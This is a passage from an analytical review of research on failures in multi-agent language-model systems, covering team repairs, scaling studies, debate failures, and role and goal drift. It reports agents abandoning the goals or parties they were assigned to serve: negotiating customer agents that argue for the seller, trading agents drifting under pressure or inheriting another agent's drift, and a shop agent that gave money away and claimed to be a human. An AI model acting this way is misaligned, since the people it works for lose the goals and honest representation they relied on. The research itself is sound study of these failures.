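One repair rewrote the agents' instructions. The product officer had been ending discussions too early, so the new instructions let only the senior agent in a conversation end it. They also required reviewers to look for edge cases specific to the task. This version completed 11 tasks. The other repair changed the order of work. ChatDev normally goes through its phases once, but this version looped back until the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds. It completed 13 tasks.

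They also repaired a mathematics team built with AG2. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version got right.

| Version | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0 | 89.6 | 84.75 | 84.25 |
| Better instructions | 34.4 | 90.3 | 89.75 | 89.00 |
| New arrangement | 40.6 | 91.5 | 85.50 | 88.83 |

Three or five extra tasks out of 32 could be luck. If the looping version were no better than the original, each task whose result changed would be as likely to get worse as to get better. Even if the five-task gain came from five improvements and no losses, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). If some tasks got worse and more than five got better, the same net gain would be even more likely by chance. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, ChatDev had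 little room to improve, and the repairs added less than two points.

The AG2 results are firmer, because Cemri and colleagues ran each version six times on 200 school mathematics problems, which other researchers had altered to trip up models. The original team had two agents, one of which could run Python code. The improved instructions set out the steps more clearly and required the agents to verify their answer. The new team had three agents, a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

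With GPT-4o, both repaired versions beat the original, with a p-value of 0.03 on a Wilcoxon test, which compares results by rank. If the test paired the repetitions, the repaired versions must have won all six, because 0.03 is the lowest p-value that six pairs can produce. With GPT-4, only the better instructions helped. The three-agent organisation, which had worked with GPT-4o, gained 0.75 points, with a p-value of 0.4.

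The better instructions also told the agents what to answer when a problem lacked necessary data. In the trace described earlier, two AG2 agents stalled on such a problem, with one repeating "continue". Part of the five-point gain may therefore come from guidance that a single agent could have followed equally well.

Cemri and colleagues also labelled the runs before and after the repairs, and concluded that new arrangements removed more failure modes than new instructions did in both systems. Yet in AG2 the new arrangement gave no more right answers than the new instructions, and with GPT-4 it gave clearly fewer. A team can evidently have fewer labelled failures without being right more often, so a drop in those failures is weaker evidence of a repair than a rise in completed tasks. Cemri and colleagues considered neither repair of ChatDev a substantial improvement, and 19 of the 32 programs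 still failed under the better one.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues tested organisation on a much larger scale, comparing a single agent with the independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams described at the start. They used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight models on two of the benchmarks), which made 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total number of steps, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than the lone agent.

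The table shows the single agent's average score on each benchmark and the highest and lowest changes that Kim and colleagues report for a team. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | One agent | Highest change | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
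| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The average change across all benchmarks and arrangements was −0.3%, but this conceals large differences between them. In the financial tasks, one of the two extremes, the traces show that a centralised team could assign news and regulation to one agent, company filings to another and operations to a third, while a single agent searched these topics one after another and covered none in depth. Even the independent team, whose members never communicate, gained 57%, so most of the benefit came from covering more material in parallel.

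Tasks in Minecraft cannot be split this way. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it, in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between them took up steps the team needed for planning.

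Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams, where an orchestrator checks the work, only 4.4 times. Decentralised teams come out at 7.8 and hybrid ones at 5.1. These figures sound as though a team without a checker gives 17 times as many wrong answers, which is impossible when a single agent already fails more than half the time. They measure how much extra computation coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the traces. For wrong answers, Kim and colleagues use a different ratio:

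Amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

Independent teams succeeded in 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents in 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often (63.0% against 53.4%). Across the team types, this task-level ratio ranges from about 1.1 to 1.3. Checking still seems to help, but the benefit is far smaller than in the headline numbers.

Other controlled tests of organisation are smaller. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's comparison of five ways of coordinating agents used only 100 questions, so it could have missed a moderate effect. MAS-FIRE gives stronger evidence that organisation helps, since teams with looping workflows resisted inserted faults much better than teams with straight-line ones. ChatDev's better repair was also a loop. But a team that copes well with inserted faults may not be good at avoiding its own.

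### How well the measurements predict the next team

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to their results, a formula that predicts a configuration's score from a weighted sum of measurements. The measurements include the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score on the same benchmark, and how much the agents communicate. Some terms multiply two measurements, so the effect of one can depend on the other.

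The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 0 for a formula that does no better than always guessing the average and 1 for one that predicts perfectly. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula on four-fifths of the configurations, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every configuration. The R² was 0.373, so the formula accounts for a little over a third of the variation.

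A version of the formula with only four parameters, for the model's capability, the tools and the number of agents, reached an R² of 0.360. The other 16 parameters, which describe how the team coordinates, added 0.013, while R² varied by about 0.17 from one fold of the data to another. The full formula also has the highest score of the four versions on the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, though Kim and colleagues present the full formula as the best on this criterion. Measuring capability instead by the model's own average score as a single agent on the six benchmarks raised R² to 0.413.

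The most quoted finding is that adding agents stops paying once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. It comes from two coefficients. In standardised units, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, the predicted benefit of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score. This reaches zero at P = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. The 0.236 is statistically solid. The 0.040 is not, because its confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient were exact, the break-even point could lie anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to about 0.7 above it.

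The table above has exceptions to the rule on both sides. Decentralised teams gained on office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%, and centralised teams lost heavily on command-line tasks, where it scored 34.4%. Noise may also make the rule look stronger than it is. The software and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so the measured score of a single agent that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 11 points. A lucky single-agent run raises the baseline and makes every team look worse by comparison.

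The formula ranked arrangements better than it predicted scores. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of configurations that were not used to fit it, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule that used only the model's capability. Developers can use it to choose an arrangement. The result more relevant to why teams fail is that neither the error-amplification measure nor its product with the number of tools had a significant effect once the formula included the other measurements.

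### What helps a debate

Teams that divide work can gain from covering more ground, but the members of a debating group usually all answer the same question. To find what helps such groups, Pitre and colleagues compared setups that had run on the same questions and differed in only one factor. Because they ran 252 tests, they used a correction that limits the share of false positives among the results they call significant.

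Letting the agents retrieve documents helped most by far, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining facts. It also made premature consensus and persistent wrong framing less common overall. Team size hardly mattered. On one of the sets, three agents with retrieval were right 74% of the time and seven agents 76%, while without retrieval the figures were 39% and 37%.

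Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often failed to recover after a member gave no answer. They also less often followed a member who was right. In three-agent debates, an agent that was right while the majority was wrong changed the result in 7.9% of debates, and the group overrode it in 11.4%. With seven agents, the figures were 2.5% and 17.7%. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect.

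Premature consensus, wrong framing and ignored corrections did not change significantly with team size, roles, hierarchy or choice of model. A non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no effect, and the study did not test frontier models. Still, the results cast some doubt on the idea that better organisation or a somewhat better model would stop groups from agreeing on a wrong answer. The change that worked gave the agents something outside the conversation to check their answers against. This would also help an agent working alone, and since the debates had three or more members, they can't show whether working as a group added to the benefit.

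Pitre and colleagues also tried to detect these failures early, with a program that uses only changes in the agents' answers and stated confidence to predict whether an error will begin in the next round. For premature consensus it was right in 66% of debates, compared with 56% for a program that never gives a warning. For failed recovery after a disagreement, it was right in 58%, compared with 55%. The largest gain was in predicting that a group would not recover after one agent had given no answer, where it was right in 89%, compared with 69%. They suggest responses to a warning, such as checking the evidence before the group agrees, but they tested only the predictions.

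### Findings that any agent can search

Another weakness of debates is that every agent reads what every other agent writes, so the reading grows with the group and useful findings become harder to pick out. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system without direct messages between agents. Its agents have no roles and no orchestrator. They share a store of short messages, where they can publish a message, search the store, or open a particular message by its address.

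Each message gives a sub-task, its result, a short rationale and references to the earlier messages or documents that the work relied on. The software rejects a message if a reference points to nothing or if the rationale does not explain what each reference contributed. A search returns at most a fixed number of messages, however many agents are writing. Each message *m* has a weight *s*, which starts at 0. Whenever a later message cites *m*, the weight moves part of the way towards 1:

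s ← s + α(1 − s)

All the weights also shrink a little at every step. The search ranks each message by the sum of its weight and a keyword score scaled to between 0 and 1. The method resembles how early web search engines ranked pages by the links pointing to them.

In one example, the agents had to identify a pastor in West Africa from clues about her degrees and a podcast. One agent published a candidate, then a second message confirming a clue. Another agent, searching independently, found the second message, followed its reference to the first and combined the two into an answer. Neither agent had addressed the other or waited for it.

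With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, going from one agent to sixteen raised accuracy from 38.1% to 65.3% on web research and from 24.0% to 56.0% on mathematical proofs. On software repair the gains stopped after eight agents. Qi and colleagues also built their own task, in which agents look for 20 contradictions planted in software documentation. ScaleMAS found 4.1% of them with one agent, 29.4% with sixteen and 50.9% with 128. A debating group and a system with a shared context that every agent reads did not pass 7% at any size. But the scoring did not penalise false reports, so it favoured large groups that report a lot.

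Four agents with access to one another's messages did better than four agents with private stores, and much better than four with no store:

| Four agents on Qwen3.5-9B | Web research | Proofs | Software repair | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store | 55.1% | 42.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| A private store for each agent | 46.8% | 38.0% | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| No store | 38.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 8.1% |

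About half of the gain on web research comes from agents keeping searchable notes for themselves, which a lone agent could also do. The rest comes from reading what others found. Each agent took fewer steps as groups grew, so eight agents on web research took only 5.4 times as many steps in total as one agent. This suggests that they repeated less of each other's work, though Qi and colleagues did not label the runs with MAST's failure modes.

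With eight agents, removing the citation weight from the ranking cut accuracy on web research from 60.0% to 40.8%, no better than returning the matching messages in random order. Messages that named a document containing real evidence received about twice as many citations from other agents as messages that named some other document. Adding an agent that returned only errors to seven healthy ones left the system's score on contradictions unchanged at 19.4%, while the shared-context system's score fell below 1% when one of its agents failed.

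A broken agent of this kind publishes nothing, so the test does not cover an agent that publishes a convincing mistake. Citations reward what the group already relies on. In a debate, a wrong framing takes hold when agents rely on what others have said, and a false message that attracts citations early could spread through ScaleMAS in the same way. Inserting false messages, as MAS-FIRE inserted faults, would test this.

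### The same team with a stronger model

The other test keeps the organisation the same and changes the model. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with two open models, CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion. Each combination wrote 100 programs, and the table gives the number of runs in which the automatic annotator found each failure. The table omits the three failure modes rarest in these runs.

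| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the role | 45 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Losing the conversation history | 46 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Task derailment | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Disobeying the task specification | 76 | 35 | 94 | 12 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 42 | 2 | 40 | 12 |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 93 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
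| Step repetition | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Missed termination | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Premature termination | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |
| No or incomplete verification | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |
| Incorrect verification | 69 | 12 | 56 | 32 |

The first five failures became much less common in both systems when the model improved. Role disobedience, lost history and derailment almost disappeared, even though the agents' roles and the software's handling of history stayed the same. Dividing the work among agents therefore does not make these three failures inevitable. Mismatches between reasoning and action also fell in ChatDev, from 93 runs to 20, but MetaGPT had few of them with either model.

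Step repetition and missed termination behaved differently. In ChatDev, the stronger model made no difference to either. Switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT with the weak model left repetition unchanged and reduced missed termination only slightly. Changing both the model and the organisation brought repetition down to 35 runs and missed termination to 3. A study that started from ChatDev with CodeLlama and varied one factor at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much for these failures.

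One possible explanation is that ChatDev's fixed series of two-agent conversations makes agents go over finished work whatever their ability, while MetaGPT's assembly line lets a competent model move on. But a competent model may move on too soon. Under MetaGPT, Qwen stopped before the work was complete in 47 runs, compared with 26 for CodeLlama, and it left out part of the checking about as often. Qwen's checking failures were much rarer in ChatDev, which has separate phases for review and testing. Using MetaGPT instead of ChatDev therefore partly replaced Qwen's tendency to stop too late with a tendency to stop too early.

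When both systems used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the categories of system design and misalignment between agents, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MetaGPT and found that GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures, but both models often failed at verification.

These comparisons count labels assigned by an imperfect automatic annotator. Nobody checked whether the open models' programs worked, so it is unclear how many more programs Qwen got right. The two open models also differ in size, training and developer. But label errors could hardly produce the fall from 76 to 9 or the nearly identical counts of 97 and 96.

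### Stronger models may not need the team

Better models raise the performance of single agents as well as teams. Kim and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with model capability under every arrangement, with no sign of acceleration in the range they tested. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that the benefits of multi-agent systems shrink as the underlying models improve, and that a single frontier model often does better than a team. The peer-reviewed version of Kim and colleagues' study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

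Replacing a failing team with one strong agent avoids the team's failures but doesn't show whether the team could have worked. The gains from using a team can also shrink simply because one agent already solves most of the tasks in a benchmark, leaving few for a team to add while its communication overhead stays the same. Developers then move to harder tasks, where teams may have room to help again.

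ScaleMAS tested other kinds of team with Claude 5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than Qwen3.5-9B. On web research, debating groups using Qwen got between 28% and 32% right whatever their size. Eight debating Claude agents reached 73.0%, but four Claude agents that never communicated reached 72.0% with the same amount of computing. The stronger model raised the debaters' accuracy, but the debate itself still contributed almost nothing. Eight Claude agents with a shared store reached 79.8%. Qi and colleagues compared groups with other groups that used the same amount of computing, so their results don't show what one Claude agent would have achieved with as much computing as a whole group.

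Some researchers doubt that general capability will bring the skills that teamwork needs. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang concludes from the poor results of paired coding agents that "social intelligence – not coding skill – is the key bottleneck". Developers may still train models to have social intelligence, and some have begun to do so.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* isolates agents' willingness to help in a turn-based environment where they are told to share information. They lose almost nothing by sharing it, and the group benefits. Among eight widely used models, the more capable ones were not reliably more cooperative. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that did not know how to coordinate, while small rewards for sharing helped models that could coordinate but did not. A developer who treated every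 such failure as a lack of skill would therefore apply the wrong remedy to some of them.

### Crossing the two changes

MAST's four combinations of system and model come closest to separating the two explanations, since they vary both on the same tasks. They suggest that a stronger model helps most when an agent loses track of its own job, because that agent usually has what it needs to keep doing it. Repeating finished steps and stopping at the wrong time depend on both the model and the workflow. Developers can write rules for when a run ends, but an agent still has to judge whether the work is complete. Premature consensus is the hardest to attribute to either, because it does not appear in MAST, and in the debates only access to evidence clearly reduced it.

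MAST's comparison has no single-agent baseline, however, and its strongest open model is far behind the frontier of 2026. A better experiment would test at least three models of very different strength, each in three arrangements: one agent, a team in its original form, and the same team after repair. All three arrangements would have the same tools, access to information and number of tokens. The researchers would record which tasks succeeded and which failure modes appeared, and the annotators would not know which runs had succeeded.

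If no two arrangements shared tasks, each would also need about 150 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 40%, roughly what the better ChatDev repair achieved. Nine combinations would then require 1,350 runs. Fewer would be enough if every combination attempted the same tasks, because each task could then serve as its own control. Labelling all 1,350 runs automatically would cost about $2,400 at the average of $1.80 per run that Cemri and colleagues paid, so the runs themselves would account for most of the expense.

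Tracking the performance gap between the team and the single agent as models improve would help separate two explanations of the failures. If dividing the work causes them, the gap should remain, even for the repaired team. If they come from immature technology, the gap should close, and sooner for the repaired team than for the original. The gap could also close only because both systems solve every task, so the tasks would need to be hard enough that the strongest single agent still fails on many of them.

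## Whether agents keep their roles and goals over long runs

Most of the tests described so far used short jobs, but some failures take time to develop. Over a long run, an agent can move away from its instructions so gradually that no single step looks wrong. *Role drift* occurs when an agent gradually departs from its assigned role, and *goal drift* when an agent or a composite does the same with the goal it received. Role drift mainly threatens task coherence. Goal drift matters more for AI safety, because a composite that can't keep a goal for long would also be unable to sustain a dangerous one.

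### Agents that take their partner's part

Developers ran into role drift early. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) had two GPT-3.5 Turbo agents work through tasks together, one as a user who gave instructions and the other as an assistant who carried them out. In some conversations the assistant began giving orders and the user followed them. In others the two kept thanking each other or saying goodbye, sometimes after noticing they were stuck in a loop. Li and colleagues added "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" to the assistant's prompt, and the software ended any conversation in which the assistant gave an instruction.

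Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, measured how often something similar happens between agents that represent different parties. In their main experiments, a customer agent and a seller agent negotiated over a hotel room, a car or a supply contract. Each had private instructions, its own tools and a scoring rule for its own side, and could see nothing of the other agent except its messages. An agent *echoes* when it abandons its identity and talks or decides as its partner would. In one conversation, the customer agent began to speak for the hotel and proposed a package, which the seller agent accepted.

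The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations and had GPT-4o look for echoing in those that ended in a deal. The rates depended heavily on the customer's model:

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the type of deal |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supply contracts |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the type of deal |
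| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the type of deal |

GPT-4o agreed with human readers on 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations, half with echoing and half without. Even if GPT-4o had wrongly flagged echoing in every case of disagreement, fewer than one in five of its flags would have been wrong, so labelling errors cannot explain echoing rates near 70%.

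Stronger models did not reliably echo less, since the small Llama model echoed far less than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less than those that did not (32.8% of conversations versus 37.7%), and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Telling the customer's agent that it represented only the customer's interests did not eliminate echoing in the models most prone to it.

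Customer agents echoed more than seller agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest this is because training gives models more practice at playing a business than at playing its customer. This doesn't explain the flips in *CAMEL*, where the assistant took over the user's part.

Requiring each reply to state the agent's role in a separate field reduced echoing to about 9%. The test covered only GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4, because the Gemini models could not combine tools with this format. Comparing the 9% with the overall averages exaggerates the improvement, because those averages include Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest echoing rates.

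Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and conversations with echoing lasted slightly longer than those without it (9.6 turns against 8.7). Shekkizhar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents follow their instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. But a longer conversation also gives an agent more chances to echo. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, and when they did, it began around the third or fourth turn.

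*SPASM* (2026) traces much of the problem to how the software assembles each agent's conversation history. Its experiment ran the same conversations twice with the same model and role descriptions, changing only this step. Agents often echoed when the program simply strung the messages together, but echoing disappeared with a new method of building the histories. A model that reads one undivided string of messages may have trouble telling which speaker it is supposed to be. The same repair might not work in the negotiations, where each agent already had its own version of the history.

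These rates are much higher than MAST's 1.5% for disobeying a role, but MAST's figure is a share of labelled failures, and its teams worked for one customer, while the negotiating agents had partly competing interests. When Shekkizhar and colleagues tested medical consultations, where the agents were not competing, echoing was mostly rarer. GPT-5 echoed in 2% of consultations and the Gemini models in 15–18%, though the small Llama model's rate rose to 30%.

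About 93% of all the negotiations ended in a deal, so counting completed deals would not reveal the problem. An echoing customer agent can make the pair look more united, because both agents are arguing for the seller. The pair's behaviour is then easier to explain by a single goal, although neither agent represents the customer any more.

### One agent under pressure

Studying goal drift requires a task in which every action shows which goal the agent is serving. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a simulated stock market in which an agent manages a fund called Apex Capital. The agent's instructions give it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step represents one quarter, in which the agent receives new prices and money and decides what to buy or sell. Some stocks suit the assigned goal and others suit a competing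 one, such as maximising profit.

The messages the agent reads pressure it to change goals but never directly order it to. They include news about rival funds that are doing better, emails from unhappy stakeholders, and distracting technical questions. Once the agent starts to drift, it also sees news that praises its new strategy.

Arike and colleagues compared each pressured run with a baseline run that had no pressure. If φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks suited to its assigned goal, then

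drift = φ(baseline) − φ(pressured run)

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. Negative differences count as zero, so random variation alone can produce a positive average. For example, if pressure has no effect on an agent and it is equally likely to invest 70% or 90% correctly in any run, a quarter of the pairs will have 90% in the baseline and 70% under pressure. Those pairs score 0.2 and the rest score zero, for an average of 0.05. Scores close to zero may therefore be noise, but many of the reported scores were much higher.

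The experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, the models' drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for cutting emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profit. Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal. When the instructions added that profit was the agent's only goal and it should ignore emissions, the drift almost vanished. A matching addition had the same effect for the emissions goal.

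Some of this drift may come from the model's preferences rather than forgetfulness. Arike and colleagues found that messages were most effective at drawing an agent away from its goal when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest. An agent that gives up profit for lower emissions may be following a tendency from training that its instructions did not override, so its behaviour may still fit some goal other than the assigned one. The researchers could not tell whether the profit goal was harder to keep because of such preferences or because the messages were worded differently.

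In a harder version, the agent first had to make money so that it could serve its emissions goal better later. It then had to notice that it had raised enough, switch its purchases and sell the profitable but polluting stocks. The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the 10 steps after it. They also measured drift through inaction, the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks, compared with the baseline.

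Drift grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Without added pressure, Haiku mostly bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. In 240 runs, Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks more often than in the baseline, and it drifted only slightly through inaction, even though the full runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues first replaced the first phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift mostly stayed low, so distance from the original instructions alone does not seem to cause it. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced the agent's own actions with random strings. Drift rose with the number of strings, which suggests that agents copy patterns from their own history. But most of the relevant correlations were not statistically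 significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copied the random strings would also stop trading, and so would receive the maximum drift score without having adopted the competing goal.

Finally, they had two models each continue a history written by the other. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Sonnet, and Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks when it took over from GPT-4o mini, something it never did with its own history. Most of these differences weren't significant either, but a later team used the same idea on newer models.

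### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, returned to the trading simulation with newer models from four companies, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used a score that depends on the agent's current investments, so an agent that returns to its goal can return to zero:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

Here *S* is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, *M* is the money in the others, and *T* is the total. An agent scores 0 if all its money is in the right stocks, 1 if all of it is in the wrong ones, and 0.5 if it splits the money evenly.

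Under direct pressure for 30 steps, all the newer models held to the profit goal with only minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then gave each newer model the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let it continue for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Sonnet that reason before acting usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

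In the harder version, where the goal changes partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero after a 32-step first phase. Most of the others put their new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the ones they had inherited. This resembles the drift through inaction that Arike and colleagues saw, and it could easily occur in other long projects. For example, an agent that takes over a half-finished program may write its own parts correctly but leave the previous agent's shortcuts in place.

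Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model's own history could keep it pursuing an old goal. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the software silently changed the goal in its original instructions to emissions. Qwen and the standard Sonnet kept seeking profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models switched. A single score cannot show whether an agent that kept the old goal overlooked the change or chose to ignore it. Menon and colleagues note that an agent that resists drift could also be harder to correct.

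The effect varied with the task. The researchers built a second simulation, in which an agent had to rank emergency patients by insurance status while messages and deaths pushed it to rank them by medical need. Most models that took over from GPT-4o mini in this simulation recovered fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The main trading result is also based on a single run of GPT-4o mini, which was continued by every model that inherited drift after direct pressure.

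In the experiment, one model took over a finished history as if it were the earlier part of its own run. It had no other agent to question and no reviewer, so the experiment did not test a working multi-agent system. In a team, an agent usually receives another's work as a message or a file, and may treat it more critically than its own history.

The result still matters for composites because their agents often read one another's histories. It also complicates the advice to pass on full traces, since these include every example of drift. A short message that repeats the original goal gives the next agent fewer bad examples to copy. This would be another reason to give a reviewer a fresh context, as Cognition does. The risk may be greatest when a strong model takes over a cheap one's working history.

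### Debates that get worse

Debating agents read one another's messages too, and if they keep debating after reaching their best answer, they can end with a worse one. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, call this *problem drift*. They had three agents, running mainly on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, debate for seven rounds and vote on an answer after each. In 99% of cases the agents first agreed within two rounds, so most of the debate took place after that.

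The researchers scored each round's answer against the correct one and recorded the change from the previous round. These changes add up to the difference between the current score and the first, so a debate has drifted if its current answer is worse than its first. It recovers if it later gets back to its starting score.

| Task | Drifted at some point | Of these, recovered | Better after seven rounds | Worse after seven rounds |
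|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 76.3% | 8.5% | 13.2% | 69.9% |
| News summaries | 74.6% | 19.0% | 37.9% | 54.1% |
| Following detailed instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| Algebra word problems | 8.4% | 39.1% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Questions that need several steps | 6.6% | 18.5% | 3.7% | 5.8% |

In all ten tasks tested, more debates got worse than got better. The high drift rates for translation and summaries are partly due to the scoring, which compares the wording with a reference text, so even a small change of phrase can count as drift. The lower rates for questions with fixed answers are more serious, because drift there means the group gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

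Problem drift can occur without goal drift. Eight experts examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates and found a lack of progress in 60, low-quality feedback in 45 and unclear contributions in 43. Only 35 showed an agent straying off the subject or disobeying the task's instructions. Most of the groups were still trying to answer the question, but their discussion led them to a worse answer.

The agents could see only the previous round and its chosen answer. Agents with a full record might have returned to an earlier, better solution, so these rates may not apply to teams with longer memories. The experiment also didn't test a single agent revising its own answer seven times, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from debate rather than repeated revision.

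Becker and colleagues tried to repair drifting debates by adding an agent that gave feedback after a bad round. They report that this reduced drift by 31%, but in their averages for one set of difficult questions, the number of drifting debates fell from 49.0 to 39.7, or 19%. Rerunning the bad round instead reduced it to 35.7. Both methods used the correct answers to determine when to step in. Without those answers, a model acting as judge caught 57% of the drifting rounds, but only 15% of its warnings were right.

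### A shop with a manager

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs have tried a much longer job, in which an agent runs a small shop for Anthropic's staff. In the first phase, in 2025, one agent ran the shop alone. Anthropic said the agent had to keep notes because the full history of the business would have been too long for the model to read at once. The agent lost money, and staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. An agent can therefore depart from its role even when it has no other agent to imitate.

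Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and two additional agents. One acted as chief executive, setting targets and approving the shopkeeper's financial decisions, and the other made branded merchandise. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. It rejected more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale.

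The shop still gave money away, but by another route. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training its models to be helpful. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing a price for onions months in advance, both agents were ready to accept until another employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts.

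The pair also drifted more obviously. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that they had chatted all night and moved on to "eternal transcendence", which had nothing to do with the shop. As with the endless goodbyes in *CAMEL*, no human was there to bring the agents back to their work. Stronger instructions eventually stopped these conversations.

The business improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the chief executive. It gives more credit to procedures, such as requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before answering a customer, and to the clear division of work between the shopkeeper and the merchandise agent. But the models, tools and instructions also changed, and the staff grew tired of pressing for bargains, so comparing the two phases can't show whether the larger team drifted less than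 the lone shopkeeper.

### A precise figure from a simulation

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, reports that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, when a stability index falls below 0.85. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines 12 measures, including how consistent the agents' outputs are, which tools they use, how often they agree and how often a person has to step in. The first 20 interactions of each workflow serve as the baseline.

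The figure of 73 interactions comes from 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled teams with the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models and used synthetic labels to decide which answers were correct. The pace of drift in such a simulation depends on how the modeller assumes agents behave, so the figure is a result of Rath's model and not a measurement of deployed agents.

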